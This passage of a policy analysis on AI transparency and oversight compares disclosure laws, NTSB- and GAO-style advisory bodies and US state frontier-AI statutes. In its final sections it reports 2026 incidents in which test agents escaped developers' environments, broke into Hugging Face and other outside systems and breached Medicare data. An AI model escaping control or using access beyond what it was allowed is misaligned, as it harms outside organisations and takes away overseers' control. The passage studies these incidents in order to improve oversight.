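One problem is a specification gap, meaning that the information a law requires cannot achieve the law's aim. A novelist who wants to know whether a developer trained a model on her book needs to be able to search the training data for it. California's AB 2013 only requires the developer to state whether the datasets include any copyrighted material. Lobbying explains part of the vagueness. An early version of the bill required "a description" of the data, but after industry groups objected that the bill was unworkable and threatened trade secrets, legislators changed this to "a high-level summary". They also let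 developers report the size of their datasets as a range.

Shen and colleagues also describe an enforcement gap. Unlike the state laws on frontier safety disclosures, AB 2013 names no agency to enforce it and provides no way to check whether a summary is true. The attorney general can probably sue under California's general unfair competition law, which allows civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. Even if a court counted 1,000 violations, the penalty could not exceed $2.5 million. Private plaintiffs have to show that the failure to disclose cost them money, which is harder than showing that the developer used their work. If they win, they can get only an injunction or restitution.

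Full disclosure, meanwhile, could help a copyright owner sue the developer for far more. A company that weighs these risks may prefer to disclose little. Outsiders would struggle to detect what it left out, because a model can be trained on a text without reproducing it, and can produce passages word for word that were never in its training data.

Food labels, a popular model for AI disclosure, have a similar weakness. In random samples from 1994, the US Food and Drug Administration found that labels misstated the vitamin A and C content of 48 per cent of products. The two federal agencies responsible for food labels have since stopped random checks.

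The remaining mistake is an impact gap, in which disclosure is accurate and well enforced but changes nothing. Most developers train their models on as much of the internet as they can, so a customer who dislikes the practice has few alternatives. Companies can also comply without helping anybody. When American food companies had to declare sesame as an allergen, more products began to list it, because over-reporting was unlikely to bring a penalty. An AI developer can similarly declare that its data "may include" almost anything.

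The early filings fit this analysis. OpenAI and Google posted brief, general statements, and Google's covers everything from Search to YouTube. Anthropic gave the most detail and tried to address every item on the law's list. Shen and colleagues judge that none of the three filings is specific enough to protect personal data or copyright, or to prompt a change in how companies train models.

xAI, the developer of the Grok models, instead sued to block the law, arguing that it compels speech and destroys trade secrets. The company also complained that the law does not make clear what consumers would gain from the information, which is close to Shen's own criticism. For the companies that did file, AB 2013's main problem seems to be that compliance requires so little of them.

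### Transparency scores and algorithm registers

An outside group can make company statements easier to compare by grading them. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, from researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores AI developers out of 100 on how much they disclose about their data, computing power, models and users. The average rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 40 in the 2025 edition. The researchers had changed some of the indicators and companies, so part of the fall may reflect a harder test. IBM scored 95 in 2025, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each scored 14.

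The index is simple, like the Los Angeles grades, but it measures openness, so a developer could score well by fully describing a dangerous model. Shen and colleagues add that the purpose of each of the 2023 edition's ten data indicators is unclear. A company that scores 14 can also still sell its products.

Governments have also promised to disclose their own algorithms, with patchy results. Britain has required central departments to publish records of certain algorithmic tools since 2024, though by policy rather than statute. By January 2025 the register held only 33 records, and parliament's Public Accounts Committee criticised the slow progress. In the United States, a 2020 executive order told federal agencies to publish inventories of their AI uses. Congress's audit office reported in 2023 that 15 of the 20 inventories it reviewed contained incomplete or inaccurate data.

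These figures cannot give a full compliance rate, because nobody outside the agencies knows how many tools they run. New York City's law on audits of hiring software has a similar problem. Most citizens could do little with even a complete register, because they cannot take their tax affairs or benefit claims to another government. It would mainly help journalists and lawyers who already suspect that something is wrong.

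### Who can stand in for a deciding body

Customers can pressure a company to fix a fault, as a regulator would, when the fault harms them directly, they can switch to a competitor, and someone independent has summarized the facts in a form they can compare quickly. Los Angeles diners met all three conditions. AI users might respond in the same way to a trustworthy grade for privacy or factual errors, but they are unlikely to do so for sabotage or other risks that fall mostly on other people.

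Investors care about harm to third parties only when it is expensive for the company. A high figure in the Toxics Release Inventory could mean future clean-up costs, lawsuits or tighter regulation, so shareholders had a financial reason to sell. If an AI model fails a safety test but investors expect no such costs, they may be pleased that the developer released it early. Investor pressure therefore depends partly on whether courts and regulators can impose costs later.

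Journalists and campaigners need documents that the organisation they are investigating did not select for them, and someone who can act on what they find. In 2001, 25 million students in Bangladesh started the school year without textbooks. U4 reports that the local branch of Transparency International, an anti-corruption group, investigated the shortage, and that the government then sued the institutions responsible. The campaigners supplied the evidence, but the government decided to sue.

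Courts are the closest substitute, because a judge can issue binding orders. But a judge can do so only if someone with a legal claim sues and the published facts show that the company broke an existing rule. The residents of Zanesville could use a map of water connections in court because the law already prohibited racial discrimination. If no law sets a safety standard for AI models, publishing a failed test does not create one. Courts also usually hear a case only after the harm has occurred, since until then there may be nobody with a loss to sue over.

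## Bodies that can investigate and recommend but not order

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates plane crashes, derailments and other transport accidents. It cannot write a safety rule, ground an aircraft or fine an airline that ignores its advice. Most recipients follow the advice anyway, which is evidence against the view that oversight needs binding powers. According to ISHN's *NTSB closes 8 safety recommendations*, a trade-press report from about 2019, the board issued more than 14,900 recommendations in its first 52 years, and on average over 80 per cent of them led to favourable action.

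### How the board gets its facts

Congress requires the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) to investigate every civil aviation accident in the United States and significant accidents in other kinds of transport. Investigators travel to the scene, collect wreckage and recorders, and examine them in the board's own laboratories. Board members then determine the probable cause and issue recommendations, after a public meeting in the largest cases. NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025* describes the investigation of a panel that blew out of a Boeing 737-9 near Portland, Oregon, in January 2024. Investigators found that four bolts that should have held the panel in place were already missing when the airline took delivery, a finding so specific that a manufacturer would struggle to dispute it.

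The board's powers over information are binding. Federal law lets its staff do anything necessary to conduct an investigation, including inspecting records and testing aircraft parts. The board can also subpoena documents and witnesses, and ask a court to enforce the subpoena. Its record therefore shows only that a body with the power to compel evidence can often manage without the power to order changes in conduct.

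The board also hears appeals from pilots and mechanics whom the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has penalised, but it cannot use this role to make the FAA adopt a recommendation.

### The duty to reply

U.S. Code's *Title 49—Transportation § 1135* gives the Secretary of Transportation 90 days to reply in writing to a recommendation from the National Transportation Safety Board. The reply must say whether the secretary intends to adopt all, part or none of the recommendation, with a proposed timetable for anything adopted and detailed reasons for anything refused. The board must post the recommendation and the reply in a free public database. For recommendations on airline operations, the secretary must also report to Congress each year on refusals and unfinished work, and explain any missed deadline.

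The Department of Transportation's *DOT Order 2000.2* (2026), an internal instruction, sets a shorter 30-day limit for urgent recommendations. It also requires the department's agencies to send the board regular written updates on every open recommendation.

The statute is an action-forcing rule, meaning one that requires a body to respond or decide once a stated condition is met. But the secretary only has to respond, so refusing a recommendation and giving reasons counts as compliance. Manufacturers, railways and state governments also receive recommendations, but the statute doesn't require them to respond. NTSB's *Responding to our Safety Recommendations* lists a request to respond as its first tip for recipients.

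### What the acceptance rate leaves out

The board closes a recommendation as "acceptable" when it is satisfied with what the recipient did, and as "unacceptable" when it is dissatisfied but stops pursuing the matter. In 2025 it closed 113 as acceptable and 12 as unacceptable, a success rate of 90 per cent. NTSB's *Safety Recommendation Acceptance Rates by Year* (2009) gives lower rates for earlier years, between 80.5 and 82.5 per cent for every year from 1988 to 2008. These figures vary so little that they are probably running totals.

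A recipient can also give the board an answer that the board rejects, and then do nothing. The recommendation stays open, and the 90 per cent figure excludes it. At the end of 2025, this was true of 197 recommendations to federal transport agencies and the Coast Guard.

| Recipient | Closed as acceptable in 2025 | Closed as unacceptable in 2025 | Still open after an unacceptable response |
|---|---|---|---|
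| Federal Aviation Administration | 9 | 6 | 60 |
| National Highway Traffic Safety Administration | 5 | 0 | 62 |
| Federal Railroad Administration | 5 | 0 | 38 |
| Other transport agencies and the Coast Guard | 17 | 1 | 37 |
| **Total** | **36** | **7** | **197** |

The board considers the highway agency's response inadequate on 62 open recommendations. The agency still has a perfect record for the year by the usual measure, because all five of the recommendations that were closed had acceptable responses.

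Even among closed cases, federal transport agencies and the Coast Guard satisfied the board less often than other recipients did, in 36 of 43 cases (84 per cent) compared with 77 of 82 (94 per cent). This weakens the argument that the duty to reply explains the board's success, because the recipients with that duty had the lower rate. But they may receive harder requests, since a regulator often has to write a rule for a whole industry, while a company only has to change its own practice.

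### Advice that waited for a disaster

The best-known example of ignored advice is the board's recommendation of technology that stops a train automatically when its driver misses a signal. The board first recommended it after two trains collided in Darien, Connecticut, in 1969, killing four people. Railways objected to the cost for decades. In 2008 a commuter train ran a red signal in Chatsworth, California, and hit a freight train, killing 25 people. Within weeks, Congress made the technology compulsory on many lines, but it later postponed the 2015 deadline. In 2015 a speeding train derailed in Philadelphia on a curve where the system was not yet working, killing eight people. The railways finished installing the technology at the end of 2020.

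The board's advice had been sound throughout. What changed in 2008 was that a legislature used its own power to impose it.

InvestigateTV's *Up in the Air*, an analysis of recommendations made after air disasters, also found that recipients left some pending for years and never adopted some critical ones, even as more people died in accidents. *Investigative report examines FRA inaction on safety recommendations* (2026) reports a journalism centre's finding that the rail regulator had acted on only five of 81 NTSB recommendations.

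Some of these refusals may be reasonable. Experts told InvestigateTV that agencies have limited resources and must decide whether the likely safety benefit justifies an often expensive change. The board does not have to pay for its proposals, so an agency that adopted all of them would probably waste some money.

The response to the Washington midair collision shows that action on the board's recommendations can be immediate or slow. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport, killing all 67 people aboard. In March the board issued urgent recommendations about the airspace, and the transportation secretary acted on them immediately. The board finished its investigation in January 2026 with 50 recommendations. Six months later its chairwoman said the country was no closer to fixing many of the serious safety gaps behind the collision (Homendy,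 2026, *Statement from NTSB Chairwoman Jennifer Homendy on the open recommendations*). She credited Congress with historic steps, but it had left for its summer recess without passing a final bill.

### Audit offices

National audit offices also depend on persuasion. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has a legal right to the agencies' records but cannot order them to change anything. GAO's *Performance and Accountability Report 2025* gives an implementation rate for its recommendations of 77 per cent for fiscal year 2025, against a target of 80 per cent.

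The rise from the previous year's 70 per cent may not mean that agencies have become more cooperative. GAO used to measure implementation after four years, but in 2025 it began allowing five because problems had become more complex and often involved several agencies. If each figure covers a single year's recommendations, both cover those made in 2020, and the rise would show only that agencies had implemented more of them after another year.

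The implementation rate also varies widely between agencies. The Department of Veterans Affairs had implemented 88 per cent of GAO's recommendations to it by the end of fiscal year 2025. GAO's *Director of National Intelligence* reports a rate of 55 per cent for the office that coordinates American intelligence, or 76 of 139 recommendations since 2011.

Rates are lower still for "priority" recommendations, which GAO considers the most important and thinks deserve the attention of an agency's head. GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026) for the Internal Revenue Service reports that the IRS implemented one of 26 in about nine months. The *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026) for the Department of Defense reports that the department implemented 17 of 79 in a little over a year. Low rates are unsurprising because GAO chooses priority recommendations from those that agencies have not yet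 carried out.

GAO is most powerful when Congress acts on its work. In May 2024, it reported that the Navy had started building a new class of frigate before finishing the design. In March 2025, Congress gave the programme about $1 billion less than the Navy had requested, the cost of one ship. According to GAO (2026), Congress also put more than 60 directives consistent with GAO's work into the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026.

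However, GAO's senior officials testified before Congress 46 times in 2025, down from 72 times in fiscal year 2022, partly because committees held fewer hearings.

### Why high rates overstate influence

An advisory body can raise its acceptance rate by asking for less. Suppose it has 100 possible recommendations. Sixty are easy, such as revising a manual, and recipients would adopt 95 per cent of those. Forty are expensive, and recipients would adopt 20 per cent of those. If the body issues all 100, recipients adopt 65. If it drops 30 of the expensive ones, they adopt 59 of the remaining 70. The rate rises from 65 to 84 per cent, but recipients adopt six fewer expensive reforms. If they would have made 40 of the easy changes anyway, the advice caused only 19 of the 59 changes.

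NTSB staff try to write recommendations that are actionable and measurable, and GAO aims to have 80 per cent of its recommendations implemented. These aims are sensible, but they favour recommendations that recipients can easily meet, which can raise implementation rates without anyone manipulating the figures.

An adopted recommendation can also change very little. After the 2023 derailment in East Palestine, Ohio, the board asked the county's emergency management agency to update its plans. The agency did so, and the board recorded the recommendation as fully implemented. But the agency has no legal authority over the emergency services, so its new plan only recommends that they get a train's cargo list immediately. In another case, the board asked the pipeline regulator to publish a bulletin encouraging companies to adopt safety management systems. The regulator published it, which counts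 as a success whether or not any company changed its practice.

Acceptance rates also miss some influence. In 2025 the board recorded 356 "safety actions", which are changes that organisations made in connection with its investigations. After a light rail vehicle overran its stop near Philadelphia and hit the barrier at the end of the track, the operator worked with investigators and cut the approach speed from 15 to 5 miles per hour before the board issued its final report. An acceptance rate is therefore a poor measure of influence because it can overstate or understate it. The bias towards easy requests seems more serious, though, because it affects what the body asks for.

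### What the AI institutes can borrow

The NTSB and GAO get results partly through the authority of other bodies. A regulator can turn their recommendations into rules, and a legislature can ask the regulator why it has not. The NTSB and GAO also have guaranteed access to evidence and a long record of accuracy, and government recipients of their recommendations must explain their responses. The British and American institutes that test AI models have much less of this support.

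| Source of influence | NTSB | GAO | UK AI Security Institute | US Center for AI Standards and Innovation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone able to act | Transport regulators | Congress and the agencies | No general AI regulator | No general federal AI regulator |
| Questions from a legislature | Hearings and annual reports | Congress requests or requires most of its work | Parliament can question ministers | Congress can question officials |
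| Duty to reply | The transportation secretary, within 90 days | Agencies report to Congress | None for developers | None for developers |
| Access to evidence | By law | By law | By agreement | By agreement |
| Track record | Since 1967 | Since 1921 | Since 2023 | Since 2023, under an earlier name |

The UK AI Security Institute is part of the government's science and technology department. Ministers founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, without a statute giving it power over developers. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology. It was also called the AI Safety Institute until the Trump administration renamed it in June 2025. Neither body has a statutory right to demand an unreleased model, so both need the developer's consent for access.

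The British institute and CAISI both publish some of their work. In late 2024 they released joint reports on tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The British institute also publishes research and free testing software. In 2025 CAISI published a critical evaluation of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. CAISI could download those models without anyone's permission, which may have made it easier to be blunt.

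Developers have changed their products after these tests. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a system that operates a computer for its user. In some circumstances, an attacker could have taken control of that computer and impersonated the user on other websites. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day. It also said the British institute had sent it more than a dozen reports on weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse, some of which led to fixes. Anthropic reported that it restructured its safeguards because the institutes had found a technique for getting around them.

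These are real improvements, and they came faster than the NTSB could expect from a regulator. But they come from the companies' own accounts, and they resemble the easy recommendations in the example above, since a developer already wants to fix a flaw that lets strangers hijack its customers' computers. Advice to postpone a profitable release would be a much better test of influence, and there is no comparable public example of a developer taking such advice.

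The institutes can also struggle to know when to start an investigation, which accident investigators such as the NTSB rarely do. A plane crash is usually obvious, but an AI incident can go unnoticed for weeks, even by the developer, as the Medicare breach did. An AI equivalent of the NTSB would therefore need its own way to find incidents, in addition to the reports developers are required to make.

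### Proposals for an international body

Incidents like the Medicare breach cross borders, which is one argument for an international monitor. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, describes an open letter asking European leaders to back Canada's proposal for a Technology Stability Board for AI. Three civil society organisations wrote the letter, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell.

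The letter relies on the EU rather than the new board for enforcement. It calls on the EU to use its full powers, from evaluating models to removing them from the market and fining their developers. It also calls for the EU to build the capacity to check developers' declarations, for example about computing power and test results. The signatories evidently see an international board as an addition to a regulator with binding powers.

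The name recalls the Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates financial regulators. Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, used to chair it. That board makes recommendations and reviews whether its members follow agreed standards, but it cannot legally bind them. An AI board on the same model could circulate warnings and embarrass governments that ignored them. It would have less power than the NTSB, because it could not make a company hand over evidence. In the Medicare case, it could have alerted other countries once OpenAI had confessed, but it could not have obtained the agent's records itself.

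The International Atomic Energy Agency is a stronger precedent. Its inspectors can visit nuclear sites under agreements with the countries concerned, and its board can refer violations to the UN Security Council. An AI agency with similar powers would have guaranteed access and somewhere to send its findings, but it would need the consent of the countries where the leading developers operate, above all the United States and China. The EU's push for a global AI pact had failed to win over President Trump by November 2026. Governments are more likely to agree on an advisory board, which could still be useful if they at least promised to respond publicly to its recommendations.

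### The case for keeping them advisory

A company may tell an advisory body things it would hide from a regulator. A developer that gives an unreleased model to a body with the power to fine it may be supplying evidence against itself. Its lawyers will want to limit what the testers see, and its engineers may stop volunteering their doubts. US law reflects similar reasoning about transport accidents by barring the use of National Transportation Safety Board accident reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages. Manufacturers and airlines routinely lend their engineers to the board's investigations.

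An advisory body that is separate from the regulator can also criticise it. After the 2025 midair collision near Washington, the National Transportation Safety Board found that the design of the airspace around the airport posed an intolerable risk. The FAA, which was responsible for that airspace, might have been slower to reach the same conclusion. A single AI agency that approved models and then investigated their failures would have the same conflict of interest.

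But these arguments only support denying the investigator the power to impose penalties. They do not require access to be voluntary. The NTSB can issue subpoenas and still gets candid cooperation. It can publish a damning report on Boeing and still obtain the wreckage of the next Boeing aircraft to crash. An AI institute that embarrasses a developer may not see the developer's next model, which gives it a reason to soften its findings. Private evaluators with access inside AI companies face similar pressure.

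A legislature could copy the American arrangement by giving an AI institute a right to models and records, barring its reports from use in damages suits, and requiring developers to answer its recommendations publicly by a deadline. That would probably produce better information than either voluntary testing or a regulator that everyone fears, but it would still be too slow for some decisions. Ninety days is reasonable for considering a change to railway rules, but the developer in the inspector's case released its model after three days. An adviser who finds a serious danger in that time needs to be able to call someone who has the power to stop the release.

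## State disclosure laws in the United States

California, New York and Illinois require the largest AI developers to publish safety information. These laws include specific enforcement powers, unlike AB 2013, California's law on training data. Congress has passed nothing comparable, so states have introduced nearly 1,200 AI bills and enacted 150 of them, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026).

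California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, came first. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, a year after he vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047. SB 53 took effect in January 2026. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems, and state officials concluded that SB 53 had not required OpenAI to report the break-in.

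### What SB 53 requires

The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers models whose training used more than 10^26 computing operations. Anyone who trains such a model, or starts to, is a frontier developer. Most of the duties apply to "large" frontier developers, which are those that, with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

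A large developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. The framework has to cover ten topics, including the use of outside evaluators, the protection of unreleased models from theft, and risks from models the developer uses only internally. When the developer releases a new model, it must also publish a report summarising its risk assessments, their results and the extent of outsiders' involvement. Smaller frontier developers can publish a much less detailed report, with information such as the release date and intended uses.

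A risk counts as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve a model that helps with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades its developer's or user's control.

Some information goes only to the state. A large developer sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risks from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. All frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

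### Who receives reports and who enforces the law

The Office of Emergency Services must review the incident reports that developers submit. It can then choose whether to pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or another state agency. SB 53 gives it no power to question a developer, demand documents, order a change or impose a fine.

Under SB 53, only the attorney general can seek a penalty, by suing in court. Penalties depend on severity and can reach $1 million per violation. The attorney general receives reports from employees, but the law does not require the Office of Emergency Services to forward incident reports to the attorney general or to decide anything by a deadline. A serious finding could therefore reach the state on time but stay with officials who cannot act on it.

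The public would probably not find out, because incident reports and internal-use summaries are exempt from California's public records law. From January 2027, the office must send the legislature and governor an anonymised, aggregated report each year on the incidents it has reviewed.

The penalty is also small for the companies concerned. For a developer with annual revenue of $500 million, $1 million is about 18 hours' revenue, and the leading developers earn far more. A $1 million penalty would not deter the developer in the earlier example, which gains $2 million by releasing a model three weeks early, even if the state caught and fined it every time. The release would become unprofitable only if a court counted several violations. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but they face no penalty under this clause.

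### Holding a company to its own rules

SB 53 requires a large developer to write a framework and comply with it. This makes previously voluntary promises legally enforceable, but the company still chooses what to promise, and the law sets no limit on how dangerous a model may be.

Suppose the developer in the inspector's case had promised in its framework not to release a model that gave sabotage instructions in more than 2 of 40 tests. Releasing the model after 12 failures would break that promise, and the attorney general could sue. But the developer could instead raise its limit to 15. SB 53 would require it to publish the new limit and a justification within 30 days, but no official would have to approve the limit or the justification. The developer could apparently release the model before anyone outside the company had read the new limit.

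The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. The ban would apply to a developer that reported 2 failures when there were 12, but not to one that openly adopted a lax standard.

The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, has twice accused OpenAI of breaking its own rules. One complaint, which Fortune (2026) reported in February, concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. The two organizations disagreed over whether OpenAI's main safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, required extra safeguards for any model with high cyber risk. OpenAI said the safeguards were required only if the model could also operate independently for long periods, which it believed this one could not. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous".

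The September complaint was simpler. In May, OpenAI had published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which includes risk tiers for cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that the company committed to giving each new model a tier in all four categories. It then released a preview of GPT-5.6, the full GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra without publishing any tiers.

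OpenAI told Fortune it was confident it had complied with SB 53. It had assessed the models under its Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach, and said the newer document explained how its practices matched regulatory requirements. But the Midas Project pointed out that the Preparedness Framework does not assess loss of control.

This looks like a plausible breach, though a court might accept that OpenAI had done the assessments under another name. If the court rejected that argument, the penalty would still be modest, at most $3 million if it counted the three releases or $12 million if it counted the 12 missing tiers, four per release. The Midas Project cannot ask a court to decide, because only the attorney general can sue for the penalty.

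SB 53 helped the Midas Project, a small nonprofit, in one respect. The law required OpenAI to publish its promises, so the group could compare them with the company's safety reports and find the gap without privileged access.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act became law in December 2025, and amendments in 2026 brought its text close to that of California's law. *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California* (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2026) describes the remaining differences as minor but meaningful. Illinois followed with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. All three laws use the same computing threshold (Crowell & Moring, *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*) and the same $500 million revenue test (KPMG, 2026). Only New York's law explicitly exempts universities doing academic research.

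New York's law is somewhat stricter than California's. Developers have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and, as in California, the attorney general has to sue to impose it. Amendments to the New York law removed a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk.

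The more important difference is a new oversight office inside New York's Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers. The office can make rules, so New York can add to developers' reporting duties without passing another law. California's Office of Emergency Services can make rules only to let developers follow equivalent federal reporting standards instead of the state's. California's Department of Technology must review some of SB 53's definitions every year, including who counts as a frontier developer but not what counts as an incident, and it can only recommend changes.

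From January 2028, Illinois will require large developers to publish frameworks and have outside auditors check them every year. The law's whistleblower rules and a separate duty to disclose information to the state begin in January 2027 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). New York's legislature originally passed an audit requirement too, but *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) reports that it was dropped during months of negotiations in which industry had heavy influence.

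An Illinois auditor would check whether a company had followed its own standards, but could not reject those standards as too weak. The law firm Akerman compares the approach to American securities law, which requires companies to disclose information and lets investors judge it. The comparison is imperfect because financial auditors have agreed accounting standards and a long-established profession, while the profession Illinois would rely on does not exist, according to Bramwell's *Column* (2026), an opinion piece in the trade press.

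Audits could still help where the evidence is private. Anyone could see without an audit that OpenAI had published no risk tiers, but outsiders cannot check whether a company monitors its test systems as closely as it claims. This became the central question after the incidents of summer 2026.

The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the three laws and calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. This pace of change is a good reason to keep detailed safety standards out of statutes, but reporting rules can become outdated too. New York's approach seems better prepared for this because officials can revise the rules themselves.

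### The summer 2026 testing incidents

In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models got out of the company's research environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The California Department of Justice's later lawsuit, *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, describes an attack by hundreds of agents that lasted about two and a half days. It alleges that in the preceding weeks OpenAI had ignored or missed signs that agents were outside the environment and misusing other organisations' resources. OpenAI says it did not know it had lost control until Hugging Face told it, days later.

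Other developers had similar incidents. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic explained in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) that it had told the models they were in a simulation, but a setup mistake had connected them to the internet. It judged that the models had behaved recklessly and had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, but it found no attempt at concealment in those four cases. Meta also disclosed a breakout.

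According to *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026), none of this triggered SB 53, and the public learned of the Hugging Face attack because OpenAI disclosed it. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) likewise reports that the state found the attack did not meet the law's reporting threshold. SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident.

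| What counts as a critical safety incident | How the Hugging Face attack compares |
|---|---|
| Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), or alters or steals them, and a person dies or is hurt | The agents attacked Hugging Face's systems, and there were no reported injuries |
| A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm | The agents carried out a cyberattack, but the reported damage was nowhere near 50 casualties or $1 billion |
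| The developer loses control of a frontier model, and a person dies or is hurt | OpenAI lost control, but there were no reported injuries |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and materially increases catastrophic risk | This is the closest match, but it depends on whether the agents deceived OpenAI and how much they increased the risk |

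The legislature included autonomous cyberattacks and models escaping control in its definition of catastrophic risk, but it set the reporting threshold so high that an attack of this kind could last for days without qualifying. The June breach of Australia's Medicare portal would probably have fallen outside the definition too, because nobody was physically hurt.

SB 53 gives a developer 15 days to report an incident, starting when the developer discovers it, so a company that monitors its agents badly gets more time. Even if a lower threshold had brought the Hugging Face attack under the law, OpenAI would have had nothing to report until Hugging Face contacted it.

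SB 53 does cover models before release in other ways. OpenAI's framework had to address risks from internal use, and the company had to send summaries of any assessments of those risks to the state. OpenAI may have warned officials in those summaries about test environments like the one that failed, but the summaries are confidential, and no official had to respond to them.

### OpenAI's proposed amendment

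On 21 August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law the company had opposed before it passed. Constantin reports that OpenAI was the first major AI company to call for changes to the law. It wanted the law to require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation. OpenAI wrote in a post that the rules should go beyond reporting, according to Fortune (2026).

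The proposal would cover conduct that could both bypass an outside organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. The Medicare breach would probably qualify, because the agent retrieved non-public data. The proposal might not cover an agent that broke into a company's servers but only used their computing power, or one that knocked a website offline without reading anything private.

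OpenAI used a broader standard to decide whom to warn about its own agents. Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that the company notified outside organisations if a model had bypassed their security controls or might have made an online service less available, and in some other cases where misaligned behaviour had harmed their websites or services. A legislature could reasonably adopt that standard, since OpenAI has shown that a developer can apply it.

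The request came ten days before California's legislative session ended, which left little time for an amendment. In November, a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53 still listed better reporting of serious incidents among the things California needed to do.

### The attorney general's investigation

In September, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face attack. He subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of the month (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He was also "looking very closely" at Anthropic, according to Cheng's *Rob Bonta* (2026). European officials were looking into the same incidents.

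SB 53 does not grant subpoena power. Bonta's authority most likely came from California's Government Code, which lets the heads of state departments demand documents and testimony in investigations. That authority was far more useful than anything SB 53 gives the Office of Emergency Services, because he could choose what to ask for instead of relying on OpenAI's own summaries.

Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November (Barmann, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*, 2026), about seven weeks after the subpoena. In *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the California Department of Justice accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring.

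The complaint's title page cites two older laws. California's unfair competition law prohibits unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, and public nuisance law lets the state act against conditions that harm the community at large. The state could still use SB 53 in the case, because the unfair competition law lets it treat a breach of another statute as an unlawful practice.

These laws allow courts to issue corrective orders, which SB 53's penalty clause does not. Bonta has asked for an injunction and an abatement order as well as civil penalties, so a judge could require OpenAI to change how it tests its models. Such an order might matter more to OpenAI than a $1 million penalty.

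Bonta also does not have to prove that the agents had criminal intent, a problem that arose in Australia after the Medicare breach. In his complaint, he calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and blames OpenAI's decision to test models in a flawed environment when it knew they were dangerous. OpenAI may argue that it did not foresee this attack, and the court has not yet ruled.

| Event in 2026 | Source of the duty or power | Possible consequence |
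|---|---|---|
| OpenAI publishes a safety framework | SB 53 | Outsiders can compare its promises with its conduct |
| OpenAI discloses the Hugging Face attack | None under SB 53, according to the state | Officials and the public can respond |
| The Midas Project alleges that risk tiers are missing | SB 53, if the attorney general sues | Up to $1 million per violation |
| Bonta subpoenas OpenAI | Probably the Government Code | OpenAI must hand over information |
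| Bonta sues OpenAI | Unfair competition and public nuisance law | Civil penalties and a court order to change its conduct |

California responded fairly quickly for a government. But Bonta knew about the attack he investigated because Hugging Face had noticed it and OpenAI had made it public. General law gave him strong powers once he knew about an incident but no reliable way to learn about the next one, which is the problem SB 53 was supposed to solve.

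### Evidence for later rules

The best defence of SB 53 is that it helps lawmakers write better laws later. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report led by Scott Singer, argues that policymakers face an "evidence dilemma". If they regulate AI too early, they may entrench ineffective rules, but if they wait, they may leave the public exposed to serious risks. SB 53 lets companies design their own safety practices, because they have much of the expertise, but requires them to disclose evidence that government can check. Officials can then base later rules on that evidence.

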